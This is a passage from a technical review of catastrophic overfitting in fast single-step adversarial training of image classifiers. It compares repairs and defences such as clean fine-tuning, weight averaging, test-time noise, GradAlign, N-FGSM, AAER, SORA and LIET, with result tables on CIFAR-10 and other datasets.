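Zhao and colleagues borrowed a common remedy for backdoored networks, which is to train the affected network briefly on clean data. When a network collapsed, they trained it on clean images for one epoch and then returned to single-step training. They tried five versions, which differ in the layers they retrain and in whether they first reset the early layers to random values. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, measured at the end of training. A stable run is one in which Zhao and colleagues recorded no catastrophic overfitting.

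| Fine-tuning on clean images | FGSM-RS: PGD-10 | FGSM-RS: AutoAttack | FGSM-RS: stable runs | FGSM-MEP: PGD-10 | FGSM-MEP: AutoAttack | FGSM-MEP: stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 | 13.13% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| All layers | 34.35% | 15.11% | 3 of 3 | 33.79% | 20.15% | 3 of 3 |
| Early layers only | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 | 31.16% | 20.75% | 1 of 3 |
| Early layers reset and frozen, the rest retrained | 34.04% | 15.22% | 3 of 3 | 31.16% | 20.78% | 1 of 3 |
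| Early layers reset, all retrained | 34.02% | 15.28% | 3 of 3 | 34.29% | 21.04% | 3 of 3 |
| As above, with a limit on weight changes | 33.84% | 14.93% | 3 of 3 | 25.46% | 18.50% | 3 of 3 |

Ordinary training on clean images leaves a network with almost no robustness. The single-step training after the clean epoch must have produced this robustness, so the perturbations were clearly useful again. The repaired FGSM-RS network finished above 26.01%, the unrepaired network's best accuracy under PGD-10, though part of the difference is due to extra training, since the unrepaired network collapsed at epoch 13.

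The robustness is still modest. The FGSM-RS network with all layers retrained scored 34.35% under PGD-10, but only 21.75% under 50-step PGD and 15.11% under AutoAttack.

The failures suggest that some of the damage lies in the later layers. With FGSM-RS, retraining only the early layers never worked, but every version that also retrained the later ones did. This fits Pan's finding that the weight changes during a collapse were somewhat concentrated in the later layers. Damage there cannot be the whole explanation, because with FGSM-MEP, retraining the later layers while keeping the early ones frozen failed in two of three runs.

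Zhao and colleagues also write that the benefit is temporary and that collapse "tends to reoccur". This seems to conflict with their results, where they mark all three runs as stable for most versions. Both could be true if the program repeated the clean epoch after every collapse, or if the remark refers to longer training.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan replaces the weights of a collapsing network with their running average. After each epoch, the program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and makes the replacement if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. The training method combines a loss on clean images with two terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and FGSM images close together.

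Without resets, two of four runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 collapsed and finished with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets available, all four finished between 50.19% and 50.61%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of resets, because only one of those four runs triggered one. The other three may have stayed robust by luck, since Pan notes that adding measurements to the program changes the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse.

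The run that did trigger the reset is better evidence because Pan repeated it with different settings. With a threshold of 8 points, the program reset the weights after the first abnormal epoch, and the network finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, training was identical up to epoch 18, but the reset came one epoch later and the network finished at 7.94%. Resetting at epoch 18 regardless of accuracy led to 49.99%, while adding regularisation instead of resetting led to 7.05%.

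The average updates slowly, which helps explain why one epoch mattered so much. A full epoch of about 383 batches contributes about 17% of the average, so weights from the abnormal epoch made up at most that share at the timely reset. A reset one epoch later would have included up to 32%. The method therefore works mostly by returning to weights from before the collapse, and it provides little evidence about whether a fully collapsed network can recover. It does show that a network returned to those earlier weights can train successfully on one-step perturbations, even though it had just collapsed on them.

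Resetting to the averaged weights did not help plain FGSM training. It gave 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as keeping the averaged weights from an ordinary run. With no limit on resets, the program made 68 in 100 epochs. The average also drifts in plain FGSM training, so there were no robust weights to go back to.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* kept plain FGSM training robust overall with brief spells of PGD, so Pan's conclusion that such training "cannot be saved" holds only for resets to the average. PGD gives the network new errors to learn from, while a reset returns it to a point from which the same training may fail again. The paper's much more frequent checks probably helped too.

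### Deliberate collapse with noise at test time

*Catastrophic Overfitting*, the 2024 paper on noisy inputs, tries to make use of collapse rather than repair it. The researchers first caused a collapse deliberately at 8/255, a budget at which their training was otherwise stable. They selected the channels whose output differed most between perturbed and unperturbed images. They then added a loss term that increased those differences, while the rest of the network learned to classify the adversarial examples without the selected channels. Selecting 10% of the channels caused a collapse, but 1% was not enough, and with 20% the training failed to converge.

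Their defence adds random noise to every image at test time. They argue that attacks on a collapsed network act mainly through a few sensitive channels. The noise would disrupt the attack's fine pattern, so the network could classify the image using its other channels. They call this "attack obfuscation".

The reported accuracies are high. The table compares a collapsed ResNet-18 with one that a regulariser kept stable. Both networks were trained and attacked on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and both received uniform noise of up to 16/255. APGD-T is the targeted PGD attack in AutoAttack.

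| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | APGD-T | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, with noise | 88.45% | 66.27% | 58.48% | 62.03% | 43.53% |
| Stable, with noise | 64.08% | 42.56% | 36.83% | 28.62% | 27.37% |

Noise also helped networks that had collapsed under FGSM-RS. For one trained at 16/255, it raised accuracy from 0.16% to 46.55% under PGD-50 and from 0% to 26.89% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 70.97% to 85.75%, which suggests that this network had adapted to noisy images. But the benefit depends on the training budget. At 10/255, the collapsed network with noise reached 19.45% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the stable network's 20.07%.

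Noise alone does not explain the result. An ordinarily trained network still had 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50 and AutoAttack with noise added to its inputs. Training on images with random noise but no attack did not produce robustness either. Training on one-step perturbations had therefore changed how the network responded to attacks when noise was added to its inputs, even though it had collapsed.

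#### An attacker who knows about the noise

It is much less certain that this change amounts to real robustness. An attacker who knows about the noise can include it when computing the gradient. Instead of using the gradient at a single point, the attack draws K noise samples $\eta_k$ and averages:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta+\eta_k,\,y)$$

Steps along this average raise the expected loss after the defender has added noise. None of the attacks in the paper's main results does this.

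A made-up linear example shows why it could matter. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values affects the correct class's lead with a weight of ±0.1 through the sensitive channels and ±0.01 through the rest of the network, and the signs of the two weights are unrelated. An ordinary attack follows the larger weights. At 16/255, it lowers the lead by about 19 through the sensitive channels, but its effects through the rest of the network mostly cancel, typically changing the lead by about 0.03. If noise disables the sensitive channels, only that small change remains. An attack that averages over the noise follows the smaller weights instead and lowers the lead by about 1.9. An image with a lead of 1 would then still be classified correctly under the ordinary attack but not under the averaged one.

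The defence would then depend on how robust the rest of the network is. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that their collapsed network relied on the same information as an ordinarily trained one to classify images, which is some evidence against robustness. In the 2024 paper, perturbations computed on stable networks did little harm to a collapsed one, which is some evidence for it. But perturbations made on another network are usually weaker than those an attacker can compute on the collapsed network itself, so they are fairly easy to resist.

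The 43.53% is best read as an upper limit on the collapsed network's robustness. APGD-T is normally stronger than PGD-50, and it lowered the stable network's accuracy by a further 8 points, but it left the collapsed network's accuracy 3.5 points higher than PGD-50 did. AutoAttack, which includes APGD-T, then lowered the collapsed network's accuracy by another 18.5 points, compared with 1.3 on the stable network. Either APGD-T followed misleading gradients, or the additional attacks succeeded partly because each one faced different noise. In both cases, an attack designed for this defence would probably lower accuracy further. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* points out that many heuristic defences have been broken by attacks designed specifically against them.

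### The attack or the state of the network

The repairs suggest that the network's state is the immediate reason one-step perturbations stop producing robustness. Zhao and colleagues retrained the weights on clean images, He and colleagues changed one channel, and Pan went back to averaged weights. After each repair, the same one-step attack produced robustness again. Replacing that attack with PGD for a few batches also works, so a collapsed network can still learn from perturbations that expose its errors.

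The one-step attack is still partly responsible, because training on it can make the network collapse repeatedly. In the work of He and colleagues, the network collapsed again after it was repaired, and plain FGSM training kept triggering Pan's resets. PGD training with small steps does not usually cause collapse.

The clean-data repair also casts doubt on Pan's claim that the attack becomes a "no-op". If FGSM perturbations had no effect on a collapsed network, training on them would be equivalent to training on clean images, and the epochs of single-step training after the collapse should have repaired the network as one clean epoch did. But the unrepaired FGSM-RS networks finished with no robustness to PGD, so something in the perturbed images seems to keep the network collapsed.

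The label information that He and colleagues describe could be responsible, since training does not push the network away from a shortcut that works on every training image. But FGSM-RS images also contain random noise, and the clean epoch removed both. Fine-tuning on images with noise but no FGSM step would show which of the two matters.

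## Defences that strengthen, replace or discard the weakened perturbation

Most defences based on the idea that a network collapses because the single-step attack stops causing errors either change how training computes the perturbation or change the network so that the usual perturbation keeps working. Very few discard the perturbations that fail, because after a collapse most of them do. Discarding every failure would mean training mostly on clean images, which produces almost no robustness.

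### Stopping in time

The simplest defence ends training while the single-step attack still works. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attacked one batch of training images with five-step PGD. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped and used the network from before the drop. A batch of 128 images gives a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points when accuracy is 40%, but that is precise enough to detect a drop to almost zero. The check can use training images because catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on them too.

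Early stopping rescued both of the failed runs in their comparison at 8/255. Accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from zero to 38.86% for plain FGSM and to 40.38% for FGSM-RS with a step of 16/255, but clean accuracy fell from about 85% to 71%, probably because training stopped before the learning rate had fallen far. The rate was set to rise during the first half of the 30 epochs and fall to zero during the second, and networks usually gain much of their accuracy as it falls. Judging by its running time, the plain FGSM run stopped at around epoch 19, when the rate was still about 70% of its peak.

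Early stopping sacrifices more robustness at larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion applied it to several methods at 16/255, where FGSM-RS reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD and a network trained on PGD-10 reached 30.65%. Early stopping also needs a strong enough attack to detect the collapse, since three-step PGD would have missed it in one of Pan's networks.

### Choosing the length of the step

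Stopping leaves the attack as it is. Kim and colleagues instead replace the full FGSM step with the shortest one that causes an error. For each image, the program computes a perturbation δ from a random start, divides it into c equal parts and runs the network at the end of each part. It then trains on the image moved by a fraction k* of the perturbation:

$$k^*=\min\Big\{k\in\{0,\tfrac1c,\tfrac2c,\dots,1\}:\ \text{the network misclassifies } x+k\,\delta\Big\}.$$

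If none of these points causes an error, the program uses the full perturbation. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, no perturbation is needed to cause an error, so k* is zero and the program trains on the clean image. This is one of the few cases where a defence discards a perturbation. At the start of training the network misclassifies nearly every image, so most perturbations have zero length, and the average length grows as the network improves.

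The extra tests take fairly little compute because they need no gradients. With three parts, the method runs seven forward or backward passes per batch, compared with six for training on two-step PGD, yet it finished sooner. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 200 epochs. GradAlign is the penalty on low gradient alignment, and PGD-50 is a 50-step attack.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Hours |
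|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Shortest step that causes an error, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The method prevented the collapse but made the network less robust than PGD training did. On training images the network reached nearly 100% accuracy under seven-step PGD, so the low scores on test images reflect ordinary overfitting. The search also covers only one direction, so it misses errors elsewhere in the perturbation budget. On Tiny-ImageNet the method took 25.7 hours, only slightly less than the 27.7 hours for PGD-2, and reached 7.8% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 10.3% for PGD-2.

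Other methods set the step without searching. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) makes each image's step inversely proportional to the size of its gradient. This shortens the step where the loss is steep and a full step is most likely to overshoot. In the collapse that Kim and colleagues recorded, the squared length of the gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value, so a strictly inverse rule would have cut the average step to about a sixth. But such a rule can also undershoot, as one-step DeepFool did.

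Zhao et al. (2025), a different group from the one behind the backdoor account, set each image's step size by the similarity between its starting noise and the gradient direction, according to *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026). *SORA* also compared Huang and colleagues' method with many others on six datasets, using one fixed configuration for each. Huang and colleagues' method did not consistently match the best fast methods. A formula that suits the gradients of one dataset may give steps that are too long or too short on another.

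### Dropping the smallest gradients

*ZeroGrad*, by Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), sets the small entries of the gradient, whose signs mean little, to zero before computing the FGSM step. With a threshold τ, the perturbation of pixel value i becomes

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i|\ge\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

So ZeroGrad discards part of each perturbation and keeps the rest at full strength.

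A made-up example shows why this might help. Suppose half of an image's pixel values have gradients of size 0.01 and the other half have gradients of size 0.001. Under the linear approximation, perturbing each value by ε increases the loss by ε times the size of its gradient. Leaving the values with smaller gradients unperturbed therefore reduces the predicted increase by only about 9%. It also reduces the perturbation's Euclidean length by 29%, and FGSM's approximation tends to hold better over a shorter distance.

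Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the second point, although not as a defence. They set varying shares of a perturbation's entries to zero and left the others at 8/255. The error of the linear approximation depended heavily on the overall length of the resulting perturbation, even though the largest pixel change stayed the same. This held for both FGSM and random perturbations, and for networks trained with and without attacks.

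An attacker can still change the pixels that ZeroGrad leaves unchanged, and a small gradient at the image does not guarantee a small gradient elsewhere in the perturbation budget, particularly once the loss has begun to curve. ZeroGrad also did not consistently match the best fast methods in the comparison by Teymourian and colleagues. MultiGrad, a related method from the same group, stayed robust on the harder datasets but needed substantially more computation or memory.

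### Penalising steps that lower the loss

Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, did try discarding whole training examples. They call an adversarial example abnormal if the attack lowered its loss:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\eta+\delta,\,y)\ <\ L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y),$$

where η is the random start and δ is the FGSM step. They trained with FGSM-RS at 16/255, and the network collapsed in epoch 9. A few abnormal examples had appeared before then, and the loss around them was already more curved than around normal examples. Their number rose to 19 times its earlier level in epoch 9 and to about 66 times in epoch 10. A closer look at epoch 9 showed robust accuracy falling to almost zero within 18 batches while the count of abnormal examples went from 0 to 70.

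Lin and colleagues suspected a feedback loop in which a slightly curved loss produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them makes the loss more curved, which produces more of them. When they removed the abnormal examples from training, the model still collapsed, but later. This suggests that training on abnormal examples speeds up a collapse but is not its only cause. In their view, removing the examples does not smooth the loss that produced them.

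#### The three terms of the penalty

They therefore kept the examples and added a penalty to the training loss, which they call AAER. Suppose that n of the m examples in a batch are abnormal. The penalty is

$$\text{AAER}=\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\,A+\lambda_3\max(D_{\text{abn}}-D_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big).$$

The first term, n/m, is the share of abnormal examples. The second, A, is the average amount by which the attack lowered their loss. The third penalises abnormal examples only when the attack moved the network's class scores further for them than for normal examples. Each D is the average squared distance between the scores before and after the step. The three λ values set the strength of the terms.

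The measurements from the collapsing run explain this choice of terms. Before the collapse, the attack lowered the loss of abnormal examples only slightly and moved their scores about as far as those of normal examples. By epoch 10, the drop in loss was 43 times as large. The movement of their scores peaked at about 62 times its earlier size. The scores of normal examples began to move further one epoch later, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the distortion starts with the abnormal examples. The deletion experiment is better evidence for this, because measurements taken once per epoch are coarse for an event that lasts 18 batches.

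The count n changes only in whole numbers, so it provides no gradient for training. In practice, it acts as a weight on the other terms. In a batch of 128 images, two abnormal examples would give a weight of about 0.016, and 70 would give 0.55. The penalty therefore does very little while the attack works and becomes much stronger as the attack begins to fail. It also adds little computation, since it needs no extra adversarial examples or backward pass.

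AAER keeps the attack effective by penalising the network when its loss is lower at the end of the attack step than at the start. The penalty would apply whatever the reason for the lower loss. A network that had learned to infer the label from the perturbation would also produce these abnormal examples, so the penalty would discourage that shortcut as well as simple overshooting.

The method doesn't transfer reliably between datasets. Teymourian and colleagues tried it at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset with fine textures and similar classes. The network classified 81.43% of clean images correctly but only 1.89% under AutoAttack. They also searched for better settings for earlier methods such as this one, but found either none that worked well on PathMNIST or settings that performed much worse on other datasets, including CIFAR-10.

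### Keeping the loss close to linear

GradAlign acts on the curvature itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add the following penalty to the loss on FGSM examples:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is the same gradient alignment used to study the collapse, and the program computes it for every batch with random noise η from within the budget. The perturbation is ordinary full-length FGSM, so GradAlign neither replaces nor discards it.

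The right weight, λ, depends on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. At 16/255, any value from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, but some runs collapsed at smaller values. The next table shows accuracy after 30 epochs, averaged over five seeds, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
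|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At 16/255, GradAlign raised robustness from none to most of what PGD-10 achieved. The network still had 20.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the gain was not just gradient masking. GradAlign also prevented collapse at 24/255 and 32/255, although at 32/255 the network classified only 23.07% of clean images correctly, which is too few to be useful. PGD-2 averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. A second step alone does not guarantee a working attack at that budget.

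Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared GradAlign with two other penalties on the gradient. All three prevented collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, penalising the size of the gradient gave an unstable average of 13.64%. An older method called CURE, which penalises any change in the gradient between the clean image and its FGSM version, was stable at 25.38%. So keeping gradients consistent mattered more than keeping them small. This would be expected if the collapse depends on FGSM's linear approximation, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, not its size.

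#### The cost of GradAlign

GradAlign's penalty depends on gradients, so reducing it requires differentiating them again, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. PGD-2 needs only three gradient computations per batch, compared with two for FGSM, and was slightly more robust than GradAlign at 8/255. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GradAlign took even longer than PGD-7. GradAlign is therefore more useful as evidence that a one-step attack can keep working than as a way to save time.

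GradAlign also helps little where FGSM would not collapse anyway. On ImageNet, plain FGSM remained robust at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, and adding GradAlign changed its robust accuracy by less than a percentage point. FGSM-RS, however, collapsed at 6/255 after about three epochs. This is surprising because a random start usually allows larger budgets, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the experiment over several seeds.

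#### A cheaper test of linearity

ELLE, from Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*, has the same aim but avoids the second differentiation. It picks two random points a and b within the budget, and a third point that lies a fraction t of the way from a to b. If the loss were linear, its value at the third point would be the weighted average of the other two. ELLE penalises the squared difference:

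$$\Big(L\big((1-t)\,a+t\,b\big)-(1-t)\,L(a)-t\,L(b)\Big)^2$$

Consider again the made-up loss that changes by 4k(1 − k) along the FGSM step. If a and b lie at the two ends of the step, the loss is the same at both and one unit higher halfway between them, so the penalty at the midpoint is 1. If the loss changed linearly along the step, the penalty would be zero. The penalty is calculated only from values of the loss, so training can reduce it with an ordinary backward pass.

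Like GradAlign, ELLE keeps the attack effective without changing the perturbation. Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE stayed robust on the medical datasets where many other methods failed. But it still needed substantially more computation or memory than the fastest methods, because it evaluates the network at extra points.

### Stronger noise and no clipping

N-FGSM keeps the attack working without any penalty. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, changed two details of FGSM-RS. They drew the starting noise η from a wider range, and they did not clip the result back to the budget:

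$$\delta=\eta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

Without clipping, the step keeps its full length from every starting point, so N-FGSM replaces the usual perturbation with a larger and noisier one. If the noise reaches twice the budget and the step equals the budget, a pixel value can move by up to 3ε. When the noise and the step are unrelated, the overall length is about

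$$\sqrt{\tfrac{(2\varepsilon)^2}{3}+\varepsilon^2}\,\sqrt d\ \approx\ 1.53\,\varepsilon\sqrt d ,$$

compared with εd^{1/2} for plain FGSM and about 0.89 of that for FGSM-RS with its recommended step.

De Jorge and colleagues reported that N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with about a third of the computation. The reason it works is less clear. N-FGSM computes its gradient at the noisy image, and the final example is only the length of the step away from there, so a longer total perturbation from the clean image may not make the linear approximation worse. Strong noise may also train the network to respond similarly at neighbouring points, which would keep the loss smoother. Or it may hide whatever label signal the step contains, which would fit the rival view.

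N-FGSM failed on PathMNIST in much the same way as AAER. Teymourian and colleagues measured 74.86% accuracy on clean images and 1.90% under AutoAttack.

### Filtering fine detail out of the images

Noise masks the fine detail in an image, while a low-pass filter removes that detail. The filter splits each image into patterns of different frequencies, deletes those above a chosen cutoff and recombines the rest. Training then runs ordinary FGSM on the filtered images, so this defence changes the data but not the method of computing the perturbation.

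Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used the filter mainly to test what causes the collapse. As a defence, it works only over a narrow range of perturbation sizes. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 47% at 8/255 but failed at 16/255. A filter also removes detail that a classifier may need, so it is a poor choice for datasets such as PathMNIST, whose classes differ in fine texture.

### Setting the step from the curvature

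SORA, the newest of these defences, again focuses on step length. Teymourian and colleagues first tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM perturbations of many lengths, including negative ones, which move the image in the opposite direction. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and −6/255 but high at 6/255 and −2/255. They call this uneven accuracy across perturbation sizes epsilon overfitting.

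The low accuracy at −6/255 bears on the random-label test. In the earlier two-class example, a network followed the label supplied to FGSM when its score was s = 1 + 2v − 6v³, where v is the amount of a faint pattern as a fraction of the budget. Along the step for the correct label, that score is low at 2/255 and −6/255 (0.59 and −0.03) and high at 6/255 and −2/255 (2.03 and 1.41), the same pattern as the accuracy curve. In the other example, overshooting only strengthened the correct answer. Its score, s = 1 + 2v + 6v², is 5.9 at −6/255, which predicts no errors there. One network's accuracy curve is limited evidence, and it does not show which class the network predicted at −6/255, but it looks more like the shape that the random-label result requires.

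#### How SORA works

SORA estimates how quickly the loss stops rising along the step. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, g′ the gradient at the adversarial example, and p the signs of g. The slope of the loss along the step is the sum of the absolute values of g at the start, written ‖g‖₁, and p·g′ at the end. Their ratio is

$$r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}.$$

If the loss is linear, r is 1. If the loss is quadratic, its slope changes at a constant rate, so the loss peaks 1/(1 − r) of the way along the step. For the loss 4k(1 − k), the slope goes from 4 to −4, so r is −1 and the formula correctly puts the peak halfway along the step.

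The program then follows these steps for each batch:

1. It adds random noise from within the budget and computes g.
2. For each pixel value, it draws a step length at random between zero and the current maximum, α*.
3. It moves each value by that length in the direction of its sign, without clipping the result to the budget.
4. It trains on the result. The backward pass that updates the weights also provides g′ at almost no extra cost.
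5. It updates a running average of r and sets the maximum for the next batch:

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-r}\Big).$$

The formula applies when r is below 1, and otherwise the maximum is 2ε. The constant 0.02, about 5/255, is used in place of the length of the previous step. At a budget of 8/255, the limit of 2ε applies whenever r is above about 0.68. An average r of 0.5 gives a maximum of about 10/255, and an r of zero gives about 5/255. SORA therefore replaces the fixed FGSM step with a varying one and shortens it when the attack begins to overshoot.

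#### What SORA achieved

On PathMNIST, SORA reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack, while AAER and N-FGSM kept less than 2% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet-100, SORA's 18.56% under AutoAttack was slightly above AAER's 17.18%, but its clean accuracy was 9 percentage points higher. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset.

On CIFAR-10, however, SORA kept its maximum step at the upper limit for all but a few early batches, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect. This left a one-step attack with a random start, random step lengths and no clipping to the budget, which is quite close to N-FGSM. Good results on CIFAR-10 therefore provide little evidence that the adaptive step helps.

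PathMNIST is a better test because the step length kept changing during training. Removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Giving every pixel value the same step length instead of a random one left accuracy almost unchanged, at 45.35%. These results suggest that adjusting the overall step length matters far more than the varied perturbations that Teymourian and colleagues stress.

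SORA also complicates Kim and colleagues' conclusion that each image needs its own perturbation size, because it avoids collapse with one maximum for the whole batch. However, SORA adjusts that maximum after every batch, while Kim and colleagues' control run kept one size for a whole epoch, and a collapse can finish well before an epoch ends.

Even an adjustment after every batch may be too slow at large budgets. The running average gives each new value of r a weight of 0.05, so it would reflect only about 60% of a sudden change after 18 batches. Lin and colleagues saw a network lose nearly all its robustness in 18 batches at 16/255. SORA may get some warning. As one FGSM run began to collapse, the gradients at the two ends of the step started to diverge about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD did. But most of the tests used 8/255, where collapses may be slower, and all of these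 results come from the team that designed the method.

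## Defences that remove the information the perturbation carries

Other defences are based on the assumption that the network gets the label from the perturbation. Some are designed to keep the label out of the perturbation, and others to stop the network from responding to it. Their success is hard to interpret because many of these changes also make the network less sensitive to small perturbations of any kind. That would make FGSM's linear approximation more accurate even if no network used the label.

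### Computing the attack from another label

The earliest remedy for label leaking withholds the true label from the attack. Kurakin and colleagues pick the class ℓ that the network considers least likely and move the image towards it:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x-\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,\ell)\big).$$

The minus sign makes the step lower the loss for the label ℓ instead of raising the loss for the true label. In the ImageNet network, this change removed the advantage on perturbed images but gave almost no resistance to a multi-step attack.

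*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) instead aims the step at the most confusing class, the wrong class to which the network assigns the highest probability. It also perturbs the training label, so the target for each image is no longer simply its correct class. Wang and Zhang started from a suspected link between robustness and the size of the gradient, so even this early method was not designed only to hide the label.

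Using another label does not remove every trace of the true one. A step towards class t follows the signs of

$$\nabla_x z_t-\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

If the network assigns "cat" a probability close to 1, the sum is close to the gradient of the cat score, so that gradient still shapes the perturbation. The target can also hint at the true class. If the network mostly confuses trucks with cars, a step towards "car" suggests that the image shows a truck.

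A perturbation that targets the least likely class depends only on the image and the network, so it cannot reveal the true label of a photograph that the network has misclassified. Targeting the most confusing class does not guarantee this, because the program needs the true label to exclude it from the candidates.

### LIET

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* proposes LIET, a method that keeps the true label in the attack and tries to cancel the label information this leaves in the perturbation. LIET depends on the finding that some of this information transfers between images.

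To measure this, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the same way as He and colleagues. They then computed a perturbation for each class c on an image with little or no content, such as a uniform grey square:

$$LI_c=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_{\text{grey}},c)\big).$$

FGSM constructs this pattern to make class c less likely. The researchers added it to other images and recorded two percentages, which appear to be how often the pattern made class c more likely and how often the network predicted c. Without transfer, the expected values are about 50% and 10%.

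| Image used to compute the pattern | Label more likely, 16/255 | Label predicted, 16/255 | Label more likely, 8/255 | Label predicted, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 81.81% | 44.47% | 53.52% | 10.52% |
| Average training image | 81.36% | 45.45% | 53.84% | 10.55% |
| One test photograph | 73.08% | 26.06% | 51.18% | 10.12% |
| Uniform black | 42.20% | 20.29% | 49.89% | 10.08% |
| Random noise | 50.70% | 11.08% | 48.67% | 9.87% |

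At 16/255, patterns from a grey square caused 44% of images to be classified under the patterns' labels. This is good evidence that many images share a signal, as Zhao and colleagues' trigger account requires. However, the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

At 8/255 there was almost no transfer. He et al. used the same budget and training set-up but computed each perturbation on the image they tested, and they found a random-label accuracy of about 40%. Most of the label information at 8/255 therefore seems to be specific to each photograph, so a pattern from a grey square could not cancel it.

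Patterns computed on random noise did not transfer even at 16/255. The researchers suggest that transferable label information helps explain why different starting points for the attack prevent collapse. However, replacing an image with pure noise is a much larger change than a random start within the budget.

They also followed the grey-square patterns through training with five random seeds. At first, the pattern made its label more likely on a gradually growing share of images. That share then jumped as PGD accuracy fell to about zero. Because of the gradual rise, the network may start to use label information before it collapses. At 8/255, any such rise must have been small or brief, because the averages are close to chance.

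#### How LIET trains the network

LIET works as follows:

1. Every ten batches on CIFAR-10, or every 20 on larger datasets, the program computes a new pattern for each class from the grey image.
2. For each training image x with label y, it adds or subtracts the pattern for y with equal probability, which gives a shifted image x′.
3. It computes an FGSM perturbation δ from the gradient at x′, using the true label.
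4. It trains the network on the resulting adversarial image.

The program also replaces a random share of each pattern's entries with noise. The share is between 10% and 50% at 8/255 and up to 100% at 16/255.

The training loss has two parts:

$$L(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x),\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the network gives the same class probabilities for both images and grows as the probabilities differ more. Finally, LIET uses non-uniform label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others in unequal shares.

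Adding or subtracting the pattern at random makes its average contribution zero, so a network can no longer associate a class with one direction of its pattern. The network might still recognise the pattern whether it is added or subtracted, because cat images always get the cat pattern and never the ship pattern. The random entries would make the pattern harder to recognise.

It is not entirely clear how much of the pattern stays in the training image. The published pseudocode adds only δ to the original image, so the pattern affects only the point where the program computes the gradient. But the researchers also describe clipping the perturbation at 8/255, which would be unnecessary for a δ that already fits the budget, so their actual program probably keeps the pattern as well.

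#### What accounts for LIET's results

The researchers compared LIET with other methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and three runs each. FGSM-PGI starts attacks from perturbations accumulated during training and has its own consistency penalty.

| Method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 80.32% | 49.73% | 88.06% | 0.11% |
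| N-FGSM | 78.79% | 47.97% | 63.09% | 22.50% |
| LIET | 80.61% | 50.01% | 52.72% | 25.22% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.00% | 50.26% | 71.10% | 25.09% |

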